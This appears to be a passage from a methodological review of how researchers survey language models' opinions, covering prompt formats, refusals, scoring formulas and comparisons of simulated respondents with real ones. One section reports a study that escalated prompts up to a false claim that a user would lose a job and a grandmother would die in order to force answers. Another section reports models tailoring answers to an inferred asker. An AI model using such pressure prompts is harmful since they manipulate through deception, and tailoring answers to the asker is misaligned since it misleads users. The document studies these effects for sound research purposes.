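|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.0% | 27.8% | 22.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.5% | 31.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 49.5% | 32.8% | 24.4% |

Giving every option an equal share would score 36.3%, and all three models did worse than that when measured by letter probabilities. GPT-4 ranks worst of the three in the first column but best in the other two. Some of the difference between the last two columns is chance, because even 30 draws from the true human distribution would miss it by 11.5% on average.

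A test with a biased coin suggests why letter probabilities do so badly. Meister and colleagues told each model the coin's probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities of "H" and "T" were far from the stated odds, although the models could write a realistic series of flips or repeat the odds. Lack of knowledge can't explain this, since the prompt gave the odds. The models had concentrated probability on one option, which preference tuning tends to cause. Mathematically flattening the letter probabilities reduced GPT-4's error to 27.3%, but Llama 3's only to 46.9%.

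These prompts all named a group, so the results measure how well models imitate groups, not how they answer by default. Even the best imitation scores are modest. On two of the three question sets, crowd workers who guessed the percentages were off by 25.0%, and GPT-4 was off by 20.4%. Few survey researchers would accept people's guesses about others' opinions as a substitute for asking those others directly.

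### Forced choices and open answers

Many studies of political leanings use the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Each statement has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no middle option. The test places respondents on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

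Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier studies that gave the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick an option. When Röttger and colleagues left out that instruction, four of the ten tuned models they tried gave no valid answers. The most compliant, a model from the French company Mistral, gave valid answers to 76% of the statements. Of 100 invalid replies they read, 95% included a disclaimer that the model could not express an opinion, but 63% went on to argue both sides and 22% argued one side. Only 6% were refusals.

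More forceful instructions raised the number of valid answers from some models. The researchers tried four instructions of increasing force, the last of which claimed that the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers to at least 81% of the statements under every instruction, while GPT-4 gave hardly any. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped when the prompt mentioned harm. A study that needs valid answers therefore selects its models partly by how they respond to forceful instructions.

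Wording affected the answers even of compliant models. GPT-3.5's answers were further left and more libertarian when it was asked to "state" its opinion than when it was asked how it "perceives" a statement. Across ten such paraphrases, it switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements, and the Mistral model did so on 14.

Röttger and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and the Mistral model for open answers, such as a blog post that takes a clear stance. GPT-4 classified the stances and matched human coders on at least 99% of a checked sample. On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in open answers. The Mistral model did the same on 23. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

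That one-way movement complicates the finding that open answers were more libertarian. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) reports that 25 of the test's social statements express the authoritarian or conservative side and 10 express the opposite side. If a model agreed less often with every statement, about 71% of its changes on this scale would count as libertarian. The actual figures were 85% for GPT-3.5 and 69% for the Mistral model, so a lower tendency to agree could account for most of the apparent change in ideology. It explains less of the rightward movement on the economic scale, where the statements are almost evenly balanced.

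Leaving out a middle option can also make a model appear to have an opinion. An earlier study had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked the model to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale and found a similar ranking. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it every time. The answers on the four-point scale may still reflect a slight preference, but they can't support a claim that the model values these lives very differently.

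*The Neutral Mask* (2026) makes a similar argument about politics. Its prompts are unfinished sentences, which let the model list several perspectives, and it suggests that the left lean found with forced-choice questions may come from the format. However, *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, cites one study in which models' cultural leanings became stronger without fixed options, and another in which answers stayed fairly consistent across formats.

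### Human response effects

People's survey answers also depend on how a question is asked. People tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown (acquiescence), and in paper surveys they favor options near the top of the list. Survey researchers know roughly the direction of these effects and design surveys to account for them, for example by randomizing the order of options. The same methods would be enough for models only if models showed the same effects.

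Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested this with 2,578 pairs of questions based on Pew's. In some pairs, the second version contained a change that reliably shifts people's answers:

- It invited agreement ("Wouldn't you agree that…").
- It used "forbid" in place of "not allow".
- It reversed the options.
- It added "don't know" to a scale with a middle option.
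- It removed the middle option.

In other pairs, the second version differed only in its typing errors or scrambled letters, which people ignore. The researchers asked each of nine models every question 50 times.

No model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's on all five changes, and every model's answers shifted in response to at least some of the misspellings. The base version of Llama 2 70B came closest to the human pattern. The preference-tuned chat versions of Llama 2 were generally less sensitive than the base versions to the changes that affect people, and more sensitive to the misspellings. In 23 of the 29 cases where misspellings significantly affected both versions of a model, the effect was larger in the chat version.

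The test compares only the direction of the shifts, because Tjuatja and colleagues took the human effects from earlier research and did not test their own question pairs on people. The results still cast doubt on using such models to pre-test questionnaires, since a model that reacts to a typing error but not to a leading question would mislead a questionnaire designer. Models that closely matched Pew's answer distributions did not necessarily react as people do.

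Order effects are especially important for base models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options once the order of the options was balanced. Order affects tuned models too. Khan and colleagues gave five of them 180 questions from international surveys, reversing the answer scale or asking for the full answer text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between countries in the human data. In a separate experiment with job applications, asking for reasons before a rating significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions.

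Models can also show something like an interviewer effect, in which respondents adjust their answers to the person asking. Törnberg and Schimmel gave six tuned models the 500 Pew questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. After the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", that share fell to between 14% and 43%. When "progressive Democrat" replaced "conservative Republican", it rose only to between 85% and 93%.

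Törnberg and Schimmel explain this by saying that the models already assume the default asker expects a liberal answer. When they asked the models which answer the asker wanted on 30 of the most partisan questions, the models named the Democratic option 75% of the time, even with no information about the asker. A model could also take the sentence about the asker as an instruction to answer *as* a conservative Republican, though. Törnberg and Schimmel argue against this reading because the models that leaned furthest left also moved furthest right. But the same pattern would appear if all six models were imitating a Republican, since those that started further left had further to move. Under either reading, one sentence about the asker reversed the result, so a score from a single prompt can't be a fixed property of the model.

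### Refusals and hedges as item nonresponse

When a model gives no usable answer to a question, researchers face the same choice as when a respondent skips one. They can drop the case, fill in a value or report it separately. Suppose a base model and its tuned version each answer a policy question 1,000 times:

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 470 | 300 |
| Oppose | 450 | 100 |
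| No usable answer | 80 | 600 |
| Support if non-answers are dropped | 51% | 75% |
| Support if non-answers are split evenly | 51% | 60% |
| Lowest and highest possible support | 47% to 55% | 30% to 90% |

The tuned model expressed support in 30% of replies, compared with 47% for the base model, but dropping the non-answers makes it look as if tuning raised support by 24 points. The last row assigns all the non-answers first to one side and then to the other, so the width of the range equals the share of replies that are missing.

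Base and tuned models also fail to answer for different reasons. A base model often continues the text in the wrong format, for example by starting another question, and this may have little to do with the policy in question. Developers train many tuned models to avoid taking sides on sensitive subjects, so these models tend to leave contested questions unanswered. Dropping the non-answers then gives safer topics disproportionate weight in the average. Using letter probabilities hides the problem, because the calculation produces a full distribution however unlikely the model is to answer with any of the letters.

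A tuned model's hedge is only partly analogous to survey nonresponse. Someone who skips a question about abortion may well have an opinion that the survey failed to record, but a hedge is what the model's users would read, so there may be no hidden answer to recover. It makes more sense to count "both sides have a point" as a separate outcome than to guess which side the model would have taken. "Don't know" should also have its own category, since it can be a good answer from a person or a model.

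In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked nine tuned models to vote on 48 Swiss referenda, using the official voter information in each of the four national languages. In Romansh, Mistral's model refused to vote on 42% of the referenda and voted yes on 82% of the rest. Its yes share would be 48% if refusals counted as no and 90% if they counted as yes. Refusal rates also depended on how much information the prompt contained. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the German questions when given only a short summary, but 13% when given the full text with arguments from both sides. For xAI's Grok 4.20, longer texts increased refusals in German and French.

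Studies handle missing or invalid answers in different ways, which are easy to overlook. Tjuatja and colleagues repeated each question until the model gave a valid letter, which produces the same expected distribution as dropping the invalid replies. They left out GPT-4 because it gave too few valid answers. Törnberg and Schimmel excluded the 5% to 7% of replies that they could not read as an answer. In a separate questionnaire, Barmettler scored missing answers at the neutral midpoint and removed models that refused more than a quarter of the questions. These rules are defensible, but depending on the rule, a model that often refuses could be scored as neutral, scored as leaning to one side, or excluded.

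### Political lean depends on the instrument

Barmettler also used Smartvote, a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views. On Smartvote, 66 tuned models generally agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing ones. On the referenda, most of the eight models that answered often enough to analyze agreed most with the centrist party Die Mitte. Agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 points lower than on Smartvote, while agreement with the center-right FDP was only 6 points lower. Some of the decline comes from replacing a four-point scale with yes or no, but that alone shouldn't change which party the models agree with most.

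The centrism may partly reflect a tendency to vote no. Left-wing parties tend to support proposals for change, so a model that rejects most proposals will disagree with those parties whatever its politics. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 referenda, and it rejected progressive and conservative proposals at almost the same rate. This resembles acquiescence in reverse, and a list made up only of proposals for change can't distinguish it from ideology.

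Other ways of asking affect how strongly a model expresses a position more than which side it takes. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios in which the pressure to decide grew over four stages. The models' average commitment to a stance, on a five-point scale, rose from 3.08 for direct questions to 4.47 in the role-play. Their average political score moved by less than one point on a 200-point scale between the first stage and the last. Seven of the eight models leaned left, but some of the measured lean comes from the judges, which were also language models and scored a deliberately balanced reply about 15 points to the left of zero.

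One way to avoid hedging is to ask about facts. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 878 published economic findings for which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would predict different results. Seventeen models were more accurate when the finding matched the pro-intervention prediction, and the average gap remained under all five prompt wordings tested. Two Claude models from Anthropic were slightly more accurate when the finding matched the free-market prediction. This is fairly strong evidence that the factual predictions of most of these models lean toward the pro-intervention side, though that isn't the same as a political opinion.

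Some results are very stable. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, had five chatbot setups rate 40 actions by US presidents twice a day for 30 days. Two setups gave the same action ratings of opposite sign on the same day only about 4% of the time. The instructions stayed the same and only the order of the items changed from day to day, so the study shows that a fixed questionnaire gives repeatable results, but not that a different questionnaire would give the same ones. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight models with public weights and found that the wording, the answer format, the method of getting an answer and the language of the prompt could all change a model's political position.

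### What a sound protocol would report

A reader needs enough detail to tell a model's answers from the effects of the method. A good study would report:

- The full prompt, including any example answer and anything it implies about the asker, with the model version, temperature, number of draws and dates. Dates matter because Vasilyev found three changes in chatbot services during one month that left little or no trace in the interface.
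- The share of usable answers for each model and question, with refusals, balanced answers, "don't know" and format failures counted separately. For letter probabilities, this means the total probability of the letters before rescaling.
- The main result with non-answers dropped and with them counted, plus the lowest and highest possible values.
- The spread of results over option orders and several paraphrases, with some statements reversed so that a habit of agreeing or disagreeing cancels out.
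- Results from a second way of recording answers. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) combines multiple choice, which gives comparable numbers, with open text, which is closer to ordinary use. If a program classifies the open text, the study should give its accuracy against human coders.

Khan and colleagues also recommend registering the design in advance, since anyone who tries enough formats can find one that gives the desired answer. When comparing base and tuned models, researchers should use letter probabilities for both and also collect written answers from the tuned one. If the tuned model's written answers disagree with its letter probabilities, the apparent effect of tuning may come from how the researchers read the answers.

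## Measuring how close a model is to a population

Researchers use a formula to score the difference between the distribution of people's answers and the distribution of a model's answers. They have several to choose from, and two formulas can rank the same models in opposite orders. For example, suppose people answer a question with four ordered options, such as the one about guns, in shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% from the first option to the last.

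### Four scores

Santurkar and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is how many steps along the scale the average answer would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. With N options, the formula compares running totals:

W = |F₁ − G₁| + |F₂ − G₂| + … + |F₍N−1₎ − G₍N−1₎|

score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

F₁ is the share of people who chose the first option, F₂ is the share who chose either of the first two, and so on. G₁, G₂ and so on are the corresponding shares for the model. Dividing by N − 1, the longest possible move, keeps the score between 0 and 1. The final figure is the average score over all the questions.

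In the example, the running totals for people are 40%, 70% and 90%. A model that spreads its probability evenly has totals of 25%, 50% and 75%. These differ from the people's totals by 15, 20 and 15 points, which add up to half a step, so the model scores 1 − 0.5/3 = 0.83. A model that always gives the most popular answer has totals of 100%, 100% and 100%. These differ by 60, 30 and 10 points, which add up to one step, so it scores 0.67.

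This measure has the advantage of taking the order of the options into account. If everyone answered "A great deal", a model that always said "A fair amount" would score 0.67 and one that always said "Not at all" would score 0, while a measure that ignores order would give both the same low score. The formula assumes that all steps between options are the same size, and it makes no sense for options without an order, such as a list of religions. Santurkar and colleagues gave a final hedging option, such as "Neither", the average value of the other options. A model that always hedges therefore sits in the middle of the scale, where it can't be very far from anyone.

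Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, compared a tuned model from Anthropic with the populations of many countries. Their score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. To compute it, call the people's shares p and the model's q, and average the two for each option to get a midpoint m. Then:

KL(p, m) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ)

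score = 1 − √(½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one distribution predicts another. Some researchers use it directly, but it becomes infinite if the predicting distribution gives zero probability to an answer that the other includes. The Jensen–Shannon score avoids this by comparing both distributions with their midpoint, but it ignores the order of the options. The formula used by Durmus and colleagues calculates each country's answer shares from unweighted counts of respondents, so any imbalance in a national sample affects the score.

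The mean absolute error is simpler. It is the average gap per option in percentage points:

error = (|p₁ − q₁| + … + |p_N − q_N|) / N

It also ignores the order of the answer options and depends on how many there are. If 20% of a model's answers would have to change to match the public, the error is 20 points on a yes-or-no question, 10 points with four options and 4 points with ten. An average over questions with different numbers of options is therefore hard to interpret.

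Finally, a researcher can number the options, calculate the average answer to each question for people (x) and for the model (y), and correlate the two sets of averages across questions:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The correlation between the model's average answers and people's average answers shows whether the model's are higher on the questions where people's are higher. It doesn't measure the spread of answers or any constant error. A model whose average was one step too high on every question would still have a correlation of 1.

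| What the model does | Wasserstein score | Jensen–Shannon score | Mean absolute error | Average answer (people: 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its answers evenly | 0.83 | 0.80 | 10 points | 2.5 |
| Always gives the most popular answer | 0.67 | 0.37 | 30 points | 1.0 |
| Always gives the second answer | 0.73 | 0.30 | 35 points | 2.0 |
| Reverses the public (10/20/30/40) | 0.67 | 0.61 | 20 points | 3.0 |
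| Always gives the last answer | 0.33 | 0.13 | 45 points | 4.0 |

The third model matches the average exactly, although 70% of people disagree with it. It also has a better Wasserstein score than the second model, because the single answer that scores best on that measure is the median, not the most popular. The fourth model reverses public opinion, yet it ties with the model that always gives the most popular answer. No model could score below 0.33 on this question, so only the part of the scale from 0.33 up is useful.

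### Why an undecided model can win

The evenly spread model comes first on three of the four measures even though it contains no information about guns or people. This happens because those measures compare whole distributions, and public opinion is usually divided. A model that gives only one answer misplaces everyone who would have given another. Here that is 60% of people, while the even spread misplaces only 20%. On a yes-or-no question, a model that always gives the majority answer scores better than one that splits its answers evenly only if the majority is larger than 75%.

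Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. Someone using a model in place of a sample of the public needs it to reproduce the spread of opinion, so a model that always gave the majority view would be a poor substitute. Someone who wants to know which view a chatbot's users will hear needs the model's most likely answer, which these scores can hide. A simple addition is to report how often the model's most likely answer matches the public's most popular one. The undecided model gets no credit on that measure because it has no most likely answer.

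The problem is especially serious when researchers compare base and tuned models. Base models give near-uniform answers under balanced option orders, and these answers score fairly well by default. A tuned model that puts most of its probability on one option, however, can lose points even when that option is the majority view.

### Baselines

A score of 0.83 means little until a reader knows what an uninformative model would get. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, a collection of 20 datasets of human answers and choices, build this comparison into their score:

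S = 100 × (1 − D(people, model) / D(people, uniform))

D is the share of answers that would have to change. An even spread gets 0 and a perfect match gets 100. In the example above, the model that always gives the most popular answer gets 100 × (1 − 0.6/0.2) = −200. (In practice Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because people's own answers are sometimes uniform and the formula would then divide by zero.)

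The best of 45 models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored 40.8, and ten scored below zero. The best base model scored only 15.9, but Hu and colleagues read letter probabilities from the base models and asked the tuned models to state percentages, so the two groups differ in how they were tested as well as in training.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* applies the uniform baseline to 25 questions from the American Community Survey. All 43 models gave answers that were closer to an even spread than to the US population's answers. GPT-4 came closest to the population, but it was closer to the population than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions. The questions are a hard test because they ask for facts about the respondent that a model doesn't have, such as sex and health insurance, but the paper found similar patterns in opinion surveys.

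Researchers can estimate a realistic ceiling for the score by splitting a survey's respondents at random and scoring one half against the other. Both halves come from the same public, so they differ only by sampling error. In the example, two samples of 100 people would score about 0.95 against each other on average, and two samples of 1,000 about 0.985. A model that scores 0.90 is less than halfway between the score for an even spread (0.83) and the ceiling for samples of 1,000.

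Without a ceiling of this kind, small samples can make models appear closer to a population than real people are. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, gave 47 models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 survey questions about work. They scored the results against 263 real employees on a mixture of measures, including the answer distributions and the correlations between questions. A second sample of 100 real people scored lower than the best models, but samples of 100 were too small for the score to rank the best models against people.

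A third baseline is a real group within the population. Suppose the public in the example consists of two equally large groups, one answering 50/30/15/5 and the other 30/30/25/15. Each group scores 0.92 against the public and 0.83 against the other group. The undecided model is therefore as far from the public as the two groups are from each other. Santurkar and colleagues found that each of 60 American demographic groups was closer to the whole public than any of the nine models they tested was.

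The baseline should also match the task. For filling in missing survey answers, *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compares models with a simple program that uses only the similarity in meaning between questions, and the models do not always perform better.

### Claims about the closest group

Researchers often also report which group a model answers most like, such as young liberals. These claims are weaker than claims about the whole public because they rest on smaller samples and many comparisons.

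If 250 people split 40/30/20/10 on a question, the Wasserstein score comparing them with the undecided model has a margin of error of about 0.04. When the same people answer 100 questions, the margin for the average score falls to 0.004 if the sampling errors on different questions are unrelated, but stays at 0.04 if they are perfectly correlated. The actual margin is somewhere in between, since a sample with too many churchgoers will be off on many questions at once. Published gaps between groups are often in this range. For one of the tuned models that Santurkar and colleagues tested, the scores for the highest and lowest income groups differ by 0.016. Pew's income groups are usually larger than 250, so that gap may well be real, but the two scores alone are not enough to tell.

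Sampling error also puts small groups at a slight disadvantage, because it can only add distance to a perfect match. A model that exactly matched a group's true opinions would score about 0.97 on average against a survey of 100 members and 0.99 against a survey of 1,000. Hu and colleagues did not test combined groups, such as women aged 30 to 49, because the samples became too small.

Comparing many groups can also produce apparent differences by chance. If 60 groups were all equally close to the model and their errors were independent, the top-ranked group's score would still be too high by about 2.3 standard errors on average. Those 60 groups form 1,770 pairs, and if none of them truly differed, a test at the usual 5% level would still find nearly 90 "significant" differences. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė note that the best of their 47 model scores is likewise biased upward because it was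 selected as the best.

They handle this with a paired bootstrap. They redraw their respondents at random, with replacement, 200 times, and apply the same redraw to every model to see how much the differences between models vary. A researcher can do the same for groups by redrawing the people in each group, keeping each person's answers together, and reporting how often each group comes first. If young liberals come first in 95% of the redraws, that result is fairly safe from sampling error. If they come first in only 30%, the researcher can report only a list of groups that the data can't separate. Redrawing the questions as well would show whether the top group depends on the questionnaire.

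None of this helps if the measure itself favors some groups. In the two-group example, the undecided model scores 0.75 against the first group and 0.92 against the second because the second group's answers are more evenly spread. A researcher might mistake the higher score for evidence that the model represents the second group. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* found that, across surveys, models generally appeared closest to the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. In the Pew data, these are people on low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, the same groups that Santurkar and colleagues had found closest to base models. People over 65 have the least evenly spread answers of any age group, as do widowed people among marital statuses, and both were among the groups that all the models matched poorly.

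This undermines the suggestion that base models resemble low-income moderates because such people wrote much of the training text. It doesn't disprove it, since both explanations predict the same ranking. Three large tuned models from Meta also didn't follow the pattern on the Pew questions when the options stayed in their original order. A useful check is to score an even spread against every group and compare the resulting ranking of groups with the model's.

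### Matching every question without matching any person

A model can score perfectly on every question and still not reproduce a population. Suppose that in each of two countries, half the public says yes to each of two questions. In the first country, the same people say yes to both. In the second, the answers are unrelated, so a quarter of people give each of the four combinations. The two countries would be identical on all the measures above but have different politics.

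A model's default answers to separate questions give one distribution per question, without showing which answers the same respondent would combine. To test these combinations, researchers have to simulate individual respondents, usually by giving the model a description of a person and having it answer a full questionnaire.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, did this with six models and two surveys of Americans, the US part of the World Values Survey and the 2024 American National Election Study. They took 100 questions from each survey and sorted the real respondents into hundreds of overlapping groups by characteristics such as age and sex. For each group, the models produced 100 respondents. The distance between two respondents is the average difference between their answers. Kumagae and Kaneko find each real person's nearest generated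 respondent, and take the distance within which 95% of people have one. They then divide it by the same figure for real people and their nearest real neighbors:

respondent coverage gap = D₉₅(people to generated respondents) / D₉₅(people to other people)

A value of 1 means the generated respondents cover the population as well as another sample of people would. At 1.25, the people hardest to match are 25% further from any generated respondent than they should be.

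| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | Election study |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Six models, after correcting each question | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six models, uncorrected | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

The "independent draws" baseline picks each answer at random from the real group's answers to that question, regardless of the other answers it has picked, so it can easily produce an atheist who attends church every week. All six models did worse than this baseline. The Gaussian copula, a standard statistical method that also reproduces how strongly each pair of questions is related, came close to a real sample.

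The baselines had an advantage, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they were tested on, while the models saw only descriptions. The third row of the table removes some of that advantage by adjusting the models' answers so that, for each question, the overall share giving each answer is right. This eliminates about 40% of the excess over 1, so much of the original gap came from getting those shares wrong. But the corrected models are only slightly better than independent draws, so what they had learned about which opinions go together helped little.

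Two larger models did very slightly better than independent draws on the election study, and so did some models that could see all of a respondent's earlier answers instead of up to three. None of the variations beat the copula. Generating more respondents narrowed the gaps slowly. With 10,000 per group instead of 100, three models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while independent draws reached 1.00.

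The models also failed in different ways. Some produced only respondents close to typical people, leaving unusual people unrepresented. On the election study, three models instead produced combinations of answers far from those of any real respondent.

### Correlations between answers

A more common test compares correlations. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) calculated average answers to World Values Survey questions for ten groups, such as women, Germans and conservatives. It then correlated each pair of questions across the groups and compared the model's table of correlations with the human one. A small model told to answer as each group reached a similarity of 0.625, and versions of it trained on Reddit posts from each group reached 0.594. Random halves of the human data reached 0.999. The trained versions had been better at matching most groups'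 answers question by question, so which method was better depended on the test.

This test, however, compares groups, not individuals. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that shuffling the answers to each question among a group's members leaves the score unchanged, because the group averages stay the same. As a result, their independent draws scored 0.994, almost equal to the human ceiling of 0.995. The 2026 result therefore shows that the model gets the differences between groups wrong, and a model that passed the test could still get every individual in those groups wrong.

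*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) measured how answers to different questions correlate across respondents, without describing any respondent to the model. Four small tuned models answered 143 questions in a single conversation, many times over, and each conversation counted as one respondent. The distance between a model's correlations and a country's ranged from 1.1 to 2.1, compared with 0.64 to 0.95 between pairs of countries. A Mistral model that gave reasons before answering had the best question-by-question results. Its average answers were about as close to Americans' as those of other Western countries are, but its correlations were 1.62 away, and its answers were much more strongly correlated with one another than people's are.

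Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found the same excess when they described American respondents to three models. Answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in the human surveys. For two separate samples of people, the ratio was between 0.98 and 1.08. Correcting the overall shares for each question still left the correlations on one of the surveys at 1.54 and 2.43 times the human level. Unlike independent draws, whose answers are too weakly correlated, these simulated respondents follow party lines more closely than real people do.

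Another measure of this is the number of independent ways the answers vary, called effective dimensions. For 15 questions, the number would be 15 if all the answers were unrelated and 1 if they were all perfectly correlated. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, calculated it for about 12,400 European Social Survey respondents and for simulated versions of the same people. The real answers had 9.67 effective dimensions, while the answers from the two models had 5.03 and 5.31.

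Correlation scores can miss errors too. If every correlation in a model's table were exactly twice the human value, the two tables would still correlate perfectly, so Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė report the size of the correlations separately. Noise can also improve a score. Suppose a model's correlations between questions are four times too strong. If each answer then has a one in two chance of being replaced by a random draw from the same question's answers, the correlations fall to a quarter of their former size and match the human values, although half of the answers are random.

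Bang and colleagues found that common ways of making simulated respondents more varied, such as raising the temperature, work partly by adding randomness. They compared the simulated respondents' repeated answers with those of real people who took the same survey twice, ten days apart. For one of the models, respondents produced with these methods were only 33% to 59% as consistent as the people were. Researchers who use a correlation score therefore also need to test repeated answers, or they may mistake randomness for human variety.

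## American opinion in base and tuned models

Probably the best-known claim about American opinion in language models comes from Santurkar and colleagues. They reported that base models' answers were closest to those of moderates and people on low incomes, while OpenAI's tuned models were closest to liberals, graduates and people on high incomes. Nobody can repeat the experiment, because the nine models they tested are no longer available. OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would withdraw six of them on January 4, 2024, and AI21 Labs has since replaced the other three. The published tables are still detailed enough to check which parts of the claim the data support.

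### What OpinionQA found

The study's dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 questions from 15 polls that Pew ran on its American Trends Panel between April 2017 and July 2021. The topics include guns, race, family life and driverless cars, and each poll had between about 2,500 and 10,200 respondents. Santurkar and colleagues edited the questions so that each made sense alone, and dropped those whose wording depended on a respondent's previous answer. They compared the distribution of answers from the whole public, and from 60 groups within it, with each model's default answers, which they took from the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters. They measured how closely the distributions matched with the Wasserstein score, on which 1 is a perfect match.

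| Model | Type | Under $30,000 | $100,000 or more | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | Base | 0.833 | 0.807 | 0.810 | 0.798 |
| davinci | Base | 0.801 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.774 |
| j1-grande | Base | 0.825 | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| j1-jumbo | Base | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.796 | 0.792 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | Tuned | 0.813 | 0.790 | 0.780 | 0.788 |
| text-ada-001 | Tuned | 0.709 | 0.698 | 0.707 | 0.696 |
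| text-davinci-001 | Tuned | 0.716 | 0.710 | 0.707 | 0.715 |
| text-davinci-002 | Tuned | 0.758 | 0.764 | 0.748 | 0.767 |
| text-davinci-003 | Tuned | 0.692 | 0.708 | 0.683 | 0.721 |

The income claim is based on a reversal between base and tuned models. The base model ada's answers were closer to those of people earning under $30,000 than to those of people earning $100,000 or more, while the tuned model text-davinci-003's were closer to those of the high earners. Only two of the five tuned models showed this reversal. The other three, including two of OpenAI's, were still closer to the low earners.

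All four base models were closest to political moderates, with ada scoring 0.822 for that group. The scores for text-davinci-003 rose from 0.661 for people who call themselves very conservative to 0.721 for liberals, then dipped to 0.711 for the very liberal.

Every base model matched liberals' opinions more closely than any of OpenAI's tuned models did, so tuning did not make OpenAI's models answer more like liberals. The tuned models were even further from conservatives.

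Most of this extra distance comes from the model's one-sided answers. On a typical question, text-davinci-003 gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option. It gave more than 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden, though many Democrats did not approve of him. Santurkar and colleagues suspected that the model always gave some group's most popular answer, so they compared it with artificial versions of each ideological group in which everyone gave that group's most popular answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the artificial liberals and moderates. If they had looked only at the most popular answers, they would therefore have found that the model represented Democrats very well.

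The base models had the opposite tendency. The four of them chose "Refused" between 13% and 21% of the time, compared with 2.0% for text-davinci-003 and about 1.5% for Pew's respondents on a typical question. Choosing evenly among four opinions and a refusal option would produce 20% refusals, so the base models seem to have treated "Refused" much like any other option.

Santurkar and colleagues also name groups that all nine models matched poorly, among them people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons. The pattern is easy to see in the base models. Ada scored 0.800 with people aged 65 and over and 0.828 with those under 30, and davinci scored 0.769 with Mormons and 0.792 with Catholics. The pattern is hard to see in text-davinci-003, which scored 0.698 with the oldest group and 0.700 with the youngest, and was marginally closer to Mormons (0.696) than to Protestants (0.694).

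The averages hide differences between topics. Both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives on religion. Santurkar and colleagues measured how often the group closest to a model overall, such as one income bracket, was also closest on individual topics. It was closest on 57.5% of topics for text-davinci-003 and on between 39% and 62% for the other models. A questionnaire with a different mix of topics could therefore have changed which group was closest overall.

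### Which models were really pairs

To measure the effect of tuning, a researcher should compare a tuned model with the base model it came from. Comparing ada with text-davinci-003 doesn't do this, because text-davinci-003 came from a much larger base model. The text-davinci models had 175 billion parameters, or model weights, 500 times as many as ada.

Comparing text-davinci-003 with davinci, which was the same size, doesn't solve the problem either. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses OpenAI's documentation to describe which models were developed from which, and *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) repeats the company's description of how it trained two of them.

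| Tuned model | Starting point | Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | Supervised fine-tuning |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | Supervised fine-tuning |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | Reinforcement learning with a reward model |

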